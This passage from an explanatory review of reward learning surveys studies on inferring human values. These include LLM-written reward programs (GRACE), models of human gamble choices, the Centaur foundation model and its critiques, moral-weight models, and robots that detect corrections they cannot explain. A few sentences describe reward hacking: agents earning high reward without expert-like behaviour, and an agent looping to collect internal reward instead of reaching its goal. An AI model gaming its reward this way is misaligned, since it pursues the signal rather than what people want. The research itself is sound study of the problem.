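6. On some tasks, an agent then practises with the best function, its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

The last step exposes loopholes. If the agent earns a high reward without behaving like the expert, the next round of the search has examples of that behavior.

The measure of fit in step 2 comes from AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), a method that trains neural reward functions:

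f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

D(s) is the estimated probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to action a in that state. If π(a | s) is 0.5, a reward of 2 makes D(s) equal to 0.94, and a reward of −2 makes it 0.21. AIRL improves this fit by following gradients, while GRACE improves it through the language model's revisions.

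### Eight demonstrations against 2,000

Sapora and colleagues first tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The demonstrations came from a bot that solves the levels optimally. With eight demonstrations per level, GRACE found functions that scored every expert state in the test data above every negative state. Even a single demonstration gave useful results.

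They then trained agents on these reward functions and compared them with agents trained on GAIL's neural reward, which had 2,000 demonstrations per level. With only eight, GAIL's success rate was near zero on most levels. A third group of agents learned from the level's own reward. All three groups used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents with GRACE's rewards succeeded more often than those with GAIL's on 16 levels and equally often on the other four. Some of the success rates were:

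| Level | Level's own reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE can outperform the level's own reward because that reward comes only at the end, while a program can also reward partial progress, such as getting closer to the target.

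The factor of 250 is not due to the use of programs alone. GAIL's reward network received pictures of the grid, while GRACE's functions received an array listing the type and colour of the object in every cell. The language model had also learned about doors, keys and Python from its training text, which may have included BabyAI's published code.

Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels to rule out that last possibility. On two of them, even agents with the correct reward almost always failed, so the success rates are weak evidence about the reward functions. On the third, the agent has to open the door whose colour matches a key. GRACE beat GAIL there but did far worse than the correct reward. One level is too few to settle the question, but GRACE did much worse on it than on most of the familiar levels.

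GRACE's mistakes show that the choice of examples matters as well as their number. On OpenTwoDoors, it often wrote reward functions that ignored the order in which the agent should open the doors. On SortColors, some functions rewarded picking up and dropping both objects regardless of where they ended up. According to Sapora and colleagues, a relevant negative trajectory easily fixes such errors. A trajectory that opens the doors in the wrong order rules out the faulty function, whereas more correct demonstrations would not, because the function fits them all.

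### From named objects to joint angles

The second test used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with four simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Here the states are long lists of positions and speeds, with no doors or keys for a program to name. Sapora and colleagues ran GRACE with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation over five runs:

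| Body | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 ± 54 | 2,143 ± 80 | 2,106 ± 76 | 1,902 ± 183 | 2,056 ± 92 | 2,028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2,675 ± 292 | 2,072 ± 576 | 2,229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1,982 ± 101 | 2,108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6,239 ± 237 | 5,707 ± 210 | 6,085 ± 804 | 3,871 ± 408 | 5,521 ± 674 | 4,308 ± 306 |
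| Humanoid | 6,455 ± 302 | 5,809 ± 106 | 5,921 ± 301 | 4,772 ± 251 | 6,521 ± 337 | 6,512 ± 291 |

On the first three bodies, GRACE did about as well as GAIL with 200 trajectories or slightly better, though the differences are mostly within the variation between runs. On the humanoid, GRACE beat GAIL with ten trajectories, but with 200, both neural methods overtook it and matched the true reward. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about such long lists of numbers as text. They also say it is unclear how well GRACE could use a very large dataset.

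The GRACE paper's results table lists how many trajectories GAIL and AIRL received but gives no number for GRACE, so we can't tell from it how much data the programs saved on these tasks. GRACE also needed about 2,000 calls to a language model per task, and it added new trajectories from the learning agent to its data ten times.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Varying the amount of data and the strength of the assumptions separately shows more clearly when flexible learners overtake structured ones. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) did this for predictions of human choices. In reward learning, this corresponds to studying the choice model.

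Each problem offered people two gambles, such as 4 points with a probability of 80% or 3 points for certain. The first has the higher expected value, 3.2 points. But if people value x points at √x, the first is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the second 1.73, so they will tend to take the certain 3 points. Expected utility theory models choices in this way. In prospect theory, people also distort probabilities, for example by giving too much weight to small ones.

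Psychologists have proposed many specific formulas for these two distortions. Peterson and colleagues instead let neural networks learn the distortions, while keeping the rest of each theory fixed. They then relaxed the theory in stages, ending with an unconstrained network that took both gambles as input and could learn any relation between them and people's choices. They collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset, and tested each model on about 1,000 problems not used to train it.

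| Model | What it learns | Share of problems where it favours the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| neural expected utility | the value of each payoff | 81.41% |
| neural prospect theory | the value of each payoff and the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| unconstrained network | any function of the two gambles | 84.81% |

Theories designed by people usually did best when there was as little data as in earlier studies. The best of them was BEAST, which combines the expected value with several kinds of mental simulation. As the data grew, neural expected utility overtook every human-designed version of expected utility theory, using about a quarter of the data, and the unconstrained network eventually beat BEAST. Similarly, the version of prospect theory that researchers had come to prefer did better than another version on small datasets but slightly worse on large ones. Peterson and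 colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychologists' theories too simple.

The unconstrained network needed the most data, and it doesn't explain the choices. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked for the kinds of problem on which it did much better than the classic theories. In one kind, every outcome of one gamble was worse than every outcome of the other. Another kind involved weighing likely losses against high uncertainty. They used these findings to build a "mixture of theories", which has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities. Small networks blend these based on both gambles. When one gamble is worse in every outcome, the model instead assigns it a fixed probability of being chosen.

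The mixture favoured the majority's choice on 84.15% of problems. It predicted the choice probabilities about as accurately as the unconstrained network but needed fewer training examples. A more flexible model that contained the mixture as a special case did worse. The right restrictions still helped even with thousands of problems, but finding them had required a large dataset and a flexible network.

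After training the mixture on everyone's choices, the researchers also adjusted it to each participant using some of that person's choices. Its mean squared error on the rest was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula of prospect theory.

### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used much more data and a much more flexible model. They collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, including Peterson and colleagues' gambles, and wrote out each experiment in words. They then trained Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict the participants' responses, and called the result Centaur. They kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained only new weights added to the model, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

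Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants it had not seen and compared it with cognitive models made for each kind of experiment. They scored the models by average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did. Centaur scored 0.44, the cognitive models 0.56, and Llama, without Centaur's extra training on the study's data, 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.57 and 0.56 for the actual choice. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment, and Llama nearly matched them on average.

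Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data. One task had three slot machines, and the training data included no task with exactly three. Centaur scored 0.42 on it and the cognitive model scored 0.98, where lower is better and random guessing would score 1.10. This suggests that a general network with enough data can beat specialised models even on somewhat unfamiliar tasks.

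In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) question what these scores mean. They point out that the comparison disadvantages traditional models, because researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately. They also distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole sequence of choices. Suppose one of two slot machines pays more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. A model that always repeats the person's last choice predicts most rounds correctly, because people seldom switch, but when it generates its own choices, it never switches machines.

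Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In Namazova and colleagues' simulations of the slot-machine task, it adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training predicted less accurately but adapted more like the simple learning model that had produced the test data. (No human data were involved in this test.)

In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur's simulated choices did not show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behaviour on the same task, based on total reward and a measure of exploration. Both findings can be right, because a simulated participant can earn about as much as a person while choosing differently from round to round.

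Namazova and colleagues' third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was outside Centaur's training data. People have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A model designed for the task beat Centaur at predicting people's choices and at generating similar ones. This one test doesn't outweigh Centaur's successes on other new tasks, but it shows that a model with specialised structure can still outperform one trained on ten million choices.

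Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and when they were false and said always to answer "J". It beat them on two when given only the sequence of past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the responses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and does not truly understand the tasks.

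Their first two results may have a milder explanation. The remaining text still described each round, including the points people won or missed, and showed participants disobeying the false instruction, so a good predictor should give that instruction little weight. The two successes with choices alone are harder to explain this way. Centaur still predicted best with the original text, so it makes some use of the instructions.

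*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more fundamentally that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mental mechanisms. This is a practical problem for reward learning because Centaur outputs the probability of a response, and none of its parts represents what the person values. The unconstrained network of Peterson and colleagues has the same limitation, but their mixture contains explicit utility functions.

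A flexible predictor can still help people find such structure. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which fewer than 100 participants chose between two products after seeing expert ratings. The language model DeepSeek-R1 read the data and proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, where lower is better.

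The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the proposed model missed. In these, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules lowered the score to 71.7. The small, readable model now matched Centaur on this experiment, but the researchers had found the improvement by using Centaur, which was trained on millions of choices from other experiments.

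### When structure pays

The robot example can show how much error a wrong assumption causes at different amounts of data. The owner from the first section likes the window open only when the heating is off. A learner restricted to single-feature rules now has to tolerate some errors, and can at best conclude either that the owner likes the window open or that the owner likes the heating off. If all rooms are equally common, each rule misjudges a quarter of them. The learner will probably find one of these rules within a few dozen marks and get no better after that.

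A learner that memorises marks and guesses the rest by coin flip starts out wrong about half the rooms. It matches the restricted learner's accuracy after about 710 random marks and gets below 10% error after about 1,650. With only 50 marked rooms, the restricted learner is more accurate, even though its structure is wrong. A learner that uses the grammar for reward programs does better than both. The owner's rule is a short program in that grammar, so the refined bound guarantees an error below 10% after 118 error-free marks.

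Built-in structure saves the most data when examples are few and its assumptions are correct or nearly so. A household robot that learns from one person will usually have few examples. A chatbot developer with tens of thousands of preference pairs and a pretrained model can use much weaker assumptions about most questions. But even that developer may have very few pairs about any particular value.

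## Can a reward model be given human inductive biases?

People often know what someone wants without ever having observed them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin but is highly confident that he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. A reward model that filled gaps in its data as people do should make fewer mistakes in those gaps than one with arbitrary inductive biases.

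Researchers have tried to build in human assumptions by writing them into a Bayesian model or by giving a learner people's judgments of which things are similar. They have also trained neural networks to behave as if they had a human prior.

### Principles that cover strangers

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how children learn to weigh different people's interests. Children see a limited number of decisions, mostly by family and neighbours, and have to generalise to people they have never met.

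In their model, a person's utility includes other people's welfare as well as their own:

U(i) = (1 − γ) · R(i) + γ · Σ α(i, j) · R(j), with the sum over all other people j

R(i) is person i's own welfare, γ is the overall weight that i gives to others, and α(i, j) is how much i cares about person j. Most of α comes from general principles:

α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + Σ w(p) · f(p, i, j), with the sum over all principles p

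Here f is 1 if principle p applies to the two people and 0 if it doesn't, and w(p) is the weight i gives to the principle. The term φ covers personal attachments that no principle explains. The six principles are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (for instance, between friends) and indirect reciprocity (between members of a wider cooperative community). The weights add up to one, and γ is one minus the weight on self.

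Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.4 to kin and 0.2 to all people. Her α is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for her sister and 0.2 for a stranger. A favour would lower Ana's welfare by 1 unit and raise the other person's by 3. For her sister, the change in Ana's utility is −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.68, so she will probably do it. For the stranger, it is −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 3 = −0.04, so she is slightly more likely to refuse than to agree. Given her weights and the fact that she has a brother, a learner can predict how she will treat him. If the learner had estimated a separate α for each person instead, it would have no basis for that prediction. A group of 20 people has 380 such values of α, but only 120 weights.

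The learner infers the weights using Bayes' rule and a softmax model of choice. Under its prior, each person's weights vary around a group average, or "group norm", which the learner also infers. Observing some members of a group therefore informs its estimates of the other members' weights.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 distinct decisions, mostly by its own kin and in-group. It quickly inferred those people's weights but remained very uncertain about the other group. It also identified the cooperative community quickly, but it inferred individual friendships more slowly and less accurately because they were rare. The test favoured the learner because the simulated people made decisions the way it assumed.

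### Eight judgments per person

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar model to real judgments from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course or swerve, and different characters die in each case. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

The model first translates the characters into more abstract features. Two elderly men, for example, count as two towards "male" and two towards "old". A table of zeros and ones reduces 24 inputs to 18 features. The inputs include the 20 types of character and facts such as whether a pedestrian is crossing on red. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of the features of those who survive, and the probability of swerving follows the Bradley-Terry model. As in the earlier model, each person's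 weights vary around a group norm. The model also learns which weights tend to go together. Somebody who gives high weight to infants, for instance, may well give high weight to pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones:

| Model | Weights on | Whose weights? |
|---|---|---|
| character model | characters | one set for everybody |
| feature model | features | one set for everybody |
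| independent model | features | a separate set for each person, with no group norm |
| full model | features | a separate set for each person, linked by a group norm |

They trained all four on each respondent's first eight judgments and tested them on the other five. They report gains in accuracy from using features instead of characters, from letting individuals differ and from adding the group norm. The full model improved steadily as the number of respondents rose from 4 to 128, but the independent model did not, because it doesn't use one person's judgments to predict another's.

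Each person gave eight yes/no answers, which are too few to determine 18 weights, so much of the estimate has to come from the group norm. The experiment didn't vary the number of answers per person, so it doesn't show how many more would make the norm unnecessary.

The group norm can also make the model wrong about an unusual person. Suppose the average weight on sparing the young is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. One respondent's own answers suggest a weight of −1, with a standard error of 1. If both distributions are bell-shaped, Bayes' rule averages the two figures, weighting each by one over its variance, which gives (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 5 = 0.6. The model's estimate has this person favouring the young, although the person's own answers suggest the opposite. With 25 times as many answers, the standard error would fall to 0.2 and the estimate to −0.72.

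Response times may provide further evidence. A sample of 1,727 respondents in the United States answered faster when the model was more certain of their choice. Kim and colleagues suggest that a learner could therefore treat a quick answer as a sign that the two options are far apart in value.

### Why somebody wants something

Features and group norms help with new people and new combinations of characters. De Font-Reaulx asks how a learner could predict someone's attitude to an outcome that nobody has yet had a chance to accept or avoid. He answers that people want many things because of what those things lead to, so a learner can infer some values from other values.

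In his example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), with the sum over all outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o does not happen, both calculated from the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −10 to having the flu and 0 to staying well, and she believes the flu shot lowers her risk from 30% to 10%. If she doesn't value the shot for its own sake, its value to her is −1 − (−3) = 2. If she believed she was immune anyway, its value would be 0.

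A learner that records only the 2 can predict that Miriam will get her next shot. If it also records the reason, it can predict that she would want a pill that gives the same protection. Similarly, it can infer that people don't want an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy things they are known to care about.

De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning has neglected this structure. An IRL learner that saw Miriam get her shot might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. This criticism doesn't fully apply to methods with a planner, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, because their Q-values separate the reward of a state from the value of what it leads to. But these methods can only account for consequences that the designer has included as states. A model with no state for flu would still have to treat vaccination as rewarding in itself.

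The proposal is a theoretical argument and includes no experiment. To apply it, the learner needs evidence about a person's beliefs and other values. Miriam, for example, might instead have got the shot because her employer required it, and that reason would lead to a different prediction about the pill. De Font-Reaulx also asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless, or should act on what they would want if they knew the truth.

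### Which actions are alike?

A designer who can't write down people's assumptions can still measure which things people consider similar. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) studied learners that generalise from one case to similar ones. If a person objects to stealing candy, such a learner should predict that they also object to stealing a coin.

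Suppose the learner has two moral scores from people, 10 for "refuse to pay a taxi" and 80 for "pay for a cup of coffee". It predicts the score of "steal a quarter" as an average of the two, weighted by similarity. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction is 17 and the learner avoids stealing. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because its representation puts small purchases and small thefts close together, the prediction is 59 and the learner may try stealing to observe the result.

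Wynn and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, adapted from a dataset of moral judgments about justice. They asked 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100. Each person rated 140 pairs, so each of the 1,225 possible pairs had over 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated individual actions on ten scales, such as morality, honesty and enjoyability, with 20 people for each scale.

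The researchers then obtained similarities from 20 language models and measured how closely each model's ranking of the pairs matched the human one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.40. Each model's similarities went into a simple learner, which Wynn and colleagues tested as follows:

1. At each of 1,000 steps, the learner chooses among ten actions drawn from a set of 25.
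2. It receives a reward close to the average human score for its choice and updates its predictions.
3. It then chooses among the other 25 actions, which it has not seen, without any further learning.

An action counts as "bad" if its human score is below 50. The table shows the rank correlation, across the language models, between how closely a model matches human similarities and the learner's results. If a learner benefits from human-like similarities, the correlation should be positive for reward and negative for bad actions.

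| Scale | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Human-like similarities helped with new actions on nine of the ten scales. Wynn and colleagues report no significant benefit on the tenth, how difficult an action is, and suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

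The evidence for safer learning is more mixed. On four scales, including morality and compassion, learners with more human-like similarities took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad actions scored just below 50, and that these learners took far fewer very bad actions.

The 20 language models differ in many ways, so these correlations alone don't show that similarity to people caused the improvement. Two other tests provide better evidence. In more than 2,300 simulated runs, the researchers corrupted a perfect set of similarities by varying amounts, and performance fell as the corruption increased. With enough corruption, the learner did worse than one that ignored similarity. When the researchers blended each language model's similarities with the human ones, performance improved for every model.

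In a control experiment, a learner of the morality scores took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps when it used human similarities, and 594 when it used similarities based on the length of the descriptions. On new actions, the figures were 18 and 438. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based learner earned more during learning than the one using human similarities. Human similarities therefore help with learning human values, but not with every task.

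Wynn and colleagues also asked nine chatbots to choose actions directly, after showing them the rewards of earlier choices. Most chose fewer than one bad action on average, and the correlation between how human-like a chatbot's similarity judgments were and the reward it earned was only 0.10. The chatbots had probably learned enough about morality in training that the task was too easy to show much difference between them.

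### Practice on a psychologist's theory

Sometimes psychologists have a good theory of how people behave but very little data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, turn such a theory into a starting point for a neural network. They used BEAST, the theory of choices between gambles that did best on small datasets in Peterson and colleagues' later study. The method has three steps:

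1. Generate a large number of new pairs of gambles and have BEAST predict how often people would choose each one.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce these predictions.
3. Continue training on real human choices, with very small changes to the weights at each step.

The first two steps give the network approximately the theory's account of human choice, and the third uses the data to correct it. The result is similar to a prior centred on BEAST, although nobody explicitly assigns a probability to any hypothesis.

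Bourgin and colleagues first tested this on a 2015 competition with 60 problems for training and 30 for testing. A network trained only on the human data had a mean squared error of 0.0739, so its predicted percentages were typically off by about 27 points. BEAST was off by about 10 points, with an error of 0.0099. The pretrained network was off by about 7 points, with an error of 0.0053, so it had corrected some of BEAST's mistakes. In a 2018 competition, the same method's error was 16% lower than the winning entry's.

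They then collected choices on 13,006 problems and trained networks on different shares of about 10,400 of them, keeping the rest for testing. The table shows how much pretraining reduced the error:

| Share of training problems used | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 problems) | 0.023 |
| 25% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.00002 |

When trained on 1% of the problems, the network had an error of 0.039 without pretraining and 0.016 with it. When trained on all of them, both networks had an error of about 0.0095. The assumptions from BEAST therefore greatly reduced the error when data were scarce but had almost no effect when data were plentiful, as one would expect of a prior.

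A better model of how people choose would give reward learning a better likelihood. But neither this network nor Centaur has a part that represents what a person values.

### Describing patterns in words

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) used people's descriptions, since they had no psychological theory to simulate.

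In their task, a player uncovers tiles one at a time on a 4 × 4 board, trying to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. To create boards that people find natural, the researchers showed a participant a board with one tile covered and asked what colour would make it follow "a very simple rule". The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered. After many rounds, this process produced boards in proportion to how natural people find them. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the covered tiles in these boards and used it to generate control boards with similar statistics.

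People did better on the human boards, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning did better on the control boards, even though it had trained only on human boards. It had learned different regularities from the ones people use.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the network a second job. While it played, it also had to predict a numerical encoding of a description of the hidden board. Its training loss became

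loss = playing loss + c · description loss

where c sets how much the second job counts. Both jobs use the same internal layers, so features that help to predict the description are also available for playing. The researchers tried several kinds of description:

| What the network also had to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| nothing | control |
| a list of the red tiles' coordinates, in words | control |
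| the board itself | no significant difference |
| a program made of basic drawing steps | no significant difference |
| a program that can reuse longer sequences of steps | human |
| a description written by a person | human |

People described boards with phrases like "an uneven U shape", which compress several tiles into one idea. The programs with reusable parts were compressed in a similar way, because an algorithm called DreamCoder found sequences of steps that occurred in many boards and named each one. Boards with short human descriptions also tended to have short programs of this kind, though the correlation was only 0.18. Predicting such descriptions seems to have taught the network a similar set of patterns.

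The human descriptions made the network better on human boards and worse on control boards. This trade-off may suit a reward model, because the rewards it has to learn come from people. But in this task the rewards were known and only the boards were hidden, so the experiment doesn't test whether human descriptions help a network learn what somebody values.

### What not to copy

Some human inductive biases are bad. BEAST, for example, models people as tending to assume the worst outcome of a gamble and to treat all outcomes as equally likely. A robot should expect its owner to have these tendencies, or it will misread the owner's choices, but it should plan without them.

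A reward model for a robot's owner needs to infer how much the owner cares about other people, but it also doesn't need to copy how people come to care about each other. In the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a child infers other people's weights and then adjusts its own, partly by moving them towards the weights of the people it values, in proportion to how much it values them. Suppose a robot did the same, and valued its owner three times as much as a neighbour. If the owner gives "all people" a weight of 0.1 and the neighbour gives it 0.5, the robot would settle on (3 × 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.2, which is neither person's weight.

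The simulated child also changes its principles to fit its feelings about individuals. When a child raised with narrow values became attached to someone outside the cooperative community, it came to give a high weight to all people. A child raised with impartial values that came to hate one member of its own group ended up giving weight only to kin and direct reciprocity. People may become more or less parochial in this way, but few would want a household robot to stop caring about most of humanity after one bad experience.

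A reward model that learns from a caregiver, as children do, still has the usual problems. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained a neural network to predict a caregiver's rewards, so that an agent could keep learning after the caregiver left. The agent's task was to reach a green square on a small grid. When the network had enough training data, the agent kept reaching the square and could also handle grids with more obstacles. When the network had only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that earned it more and more internal reward, and it reached the square less often.

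It is also unclear whose biases a designer should copy. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that some societies regard favouring one's relatives as corruption and others as a duty. If a learner's prior is centred on one view, it will mislead the learner in a society that holds the other, at least until the learner has seen enough decisions there. Separate group norms help only if the learner knows which group a person belongs to and the person is fairly typical of it. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings of English-speaking internet users in the United States, and warn that these ratings don't represent everyone's views.

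Most of these results come from tasks small enough for researchers to measure the human bias directly. Collecting similarity ratings for every pair of 50 actions took 200 people, and 5,000 actions would have more than 10,000 times as many pairs. Kumar and colleagues expect human descriptions to become too expensive to collect in larger environments. They suggest asking people only about the most informative cases, or training a model on a few human descriptions and having it write the rest.

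## What happens when people value something the designers did not anticipate?

Someone decides which values a prior covers, whether a designer writes it by hand or measures it from people, and an owner may care about something else. The result then depends on whether the prior gave the owner's real preference a small probability or zero.

### Certain of the wrong rule

Suppose the household robot's owner likes a room when either the window is open or the heating is on, but not both. With both, the heat escapes, and with neither, the room is cold and stuffy. The robot considers only the 20 single-feature rules, such as "the owner likes the window open". The owner likes half of the rooms with an open window, those with the heating off, and half of the rooms with a shut window, those with the heating on. This rule is therefore correct for 512 of the 1,024 rooms, as is every other single-feature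 rule.

A robot that treated the marks as error-free would soon eliminate all 20 rules, but one that allows for mistakes never eliminates any. The true rule starts with zero probability and stays there. Suppose, as with the reward programs, that each mark has a 90% chance of matching the owner's taste, so a mark on which two rules disagree favours one of them by nine to one. After 100 random marks, two rules about different features typically differ by about seven in the number of marks they fit, just by chance. That makes one of them nearly five million (9⁷) times as probable as the other. The leading rule's advantage tends to grow with more marks, so the robot becomes almost certain of a rule that is no better than a coin flip.

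If some rooms are more common than others, the robot settles on the wrong rule that fits best. Suppose the window is shut in 80% of the rooms it sees. The rule "the owner likes the heating on" is then right 80% of the time, though it is wrong about every room with an open window. After 50 marks, it fits about 40 and a typical rival fits about 25. That difference of 15 marks gives odds of 9¹⁵, or about 200 trillion to one, in favor of the rule over that rival.

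Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so a high posterior doesn't mean a good fit. To check the fit, the robot can also estimate β, the owner's reliability in the softmax choice model. With rewards of 1 and 0, a 90% chance of a correct mark corresponds to β = 2.2. If even the best rule fits only about half the marks, the best estimate of β is close to zero. At β = 0, every mark has the same probability under every rule, so the posterior over rules stays equal to the prior and the robot doesn't become confident in a false rule. The check is much weaker when the window is usually shut. If the best rule then fits 80% of the marks, the estimate is β = 1.4, which looks like an ordinary, slightly careless owner.

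### Pushes that the robot can't explain

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The robot carries a cup along a planned path and scores paths by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table. Suppose a woman wants the cup farther from her body and pushes the arm away. The robot has no feature for that distance, but her push also happens to lower the cup. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup close to the table.

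Bobu and colleagues assume that people don't waste effort. Somebody who wants the cup nearer the table will push it straight down. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so it probably had another purpose. Their method works as follows:

1. The robot calculates how the push changes its path, and how that changes the features it knows about.
2. It finds the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
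3. It estimates β from the difference in effort.
4. It converts this estimate into a probability p that the push was about a known feature, using a set of earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the answer.
5. It updates the weights by an amount that depends on p.

The estimate in step 3 is

β = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, ‖u‖² measures effort, and k is the number of dimensions a push has. If k is 7, one for each of the arm's joints, and the push took 10 units of effort, then β is 3.5 when the gentlest equivalent takes 9 units and 0.39 when it takes 1.

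In simplified form, step 5 is

new weights = old weights − α · p · (change in features)

where α sets the size of the step. The weights are costs, so a push that lowers the cup raises the cost of being far from the table. An ordinary learner always uses p = 1. When p is zero, the weights stay as they were.

To calibrate step 4, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the robot to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. They then repeated the calculation while varying which features the robot knew about. The estimates of β were significantly higher for pushes meant to correct known features. Pushes meant to correct unknown features still changed the known features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have learned something false from them.

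### Four tasks with a cup

Twelve new participants then corrected the robot while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone tried both the ordinary learner and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. Before each task, participants saw the robot's faulty path and the path they should teach it. In the tasks with a missing feature, they also had to correct any unwanted changes their pushes caused.

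Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, report the study in more detail and extend the method to demonstrations. They measured regret, which is how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the desired path. They also measured how far the weights moved during learning.

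| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| regret | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower with the new method (p = 0.001) |
| wandering of the weights | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) | less with the new method (p = 0.0025) |

(The p in this table is the usual measure of statistical significance.) Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods. These results fit with what the method does. It stops the robot from spoiling other parts of its behaviour, but a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot should ideally detect that a feature is missing and also identify it, but that a single correction is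 very little data for this.

The study had only twelve participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The participants also knew exactly what to correct, whereas an owner at home may push the arm for several reasons at once.

### Avoiding a person or avoiding a laptop

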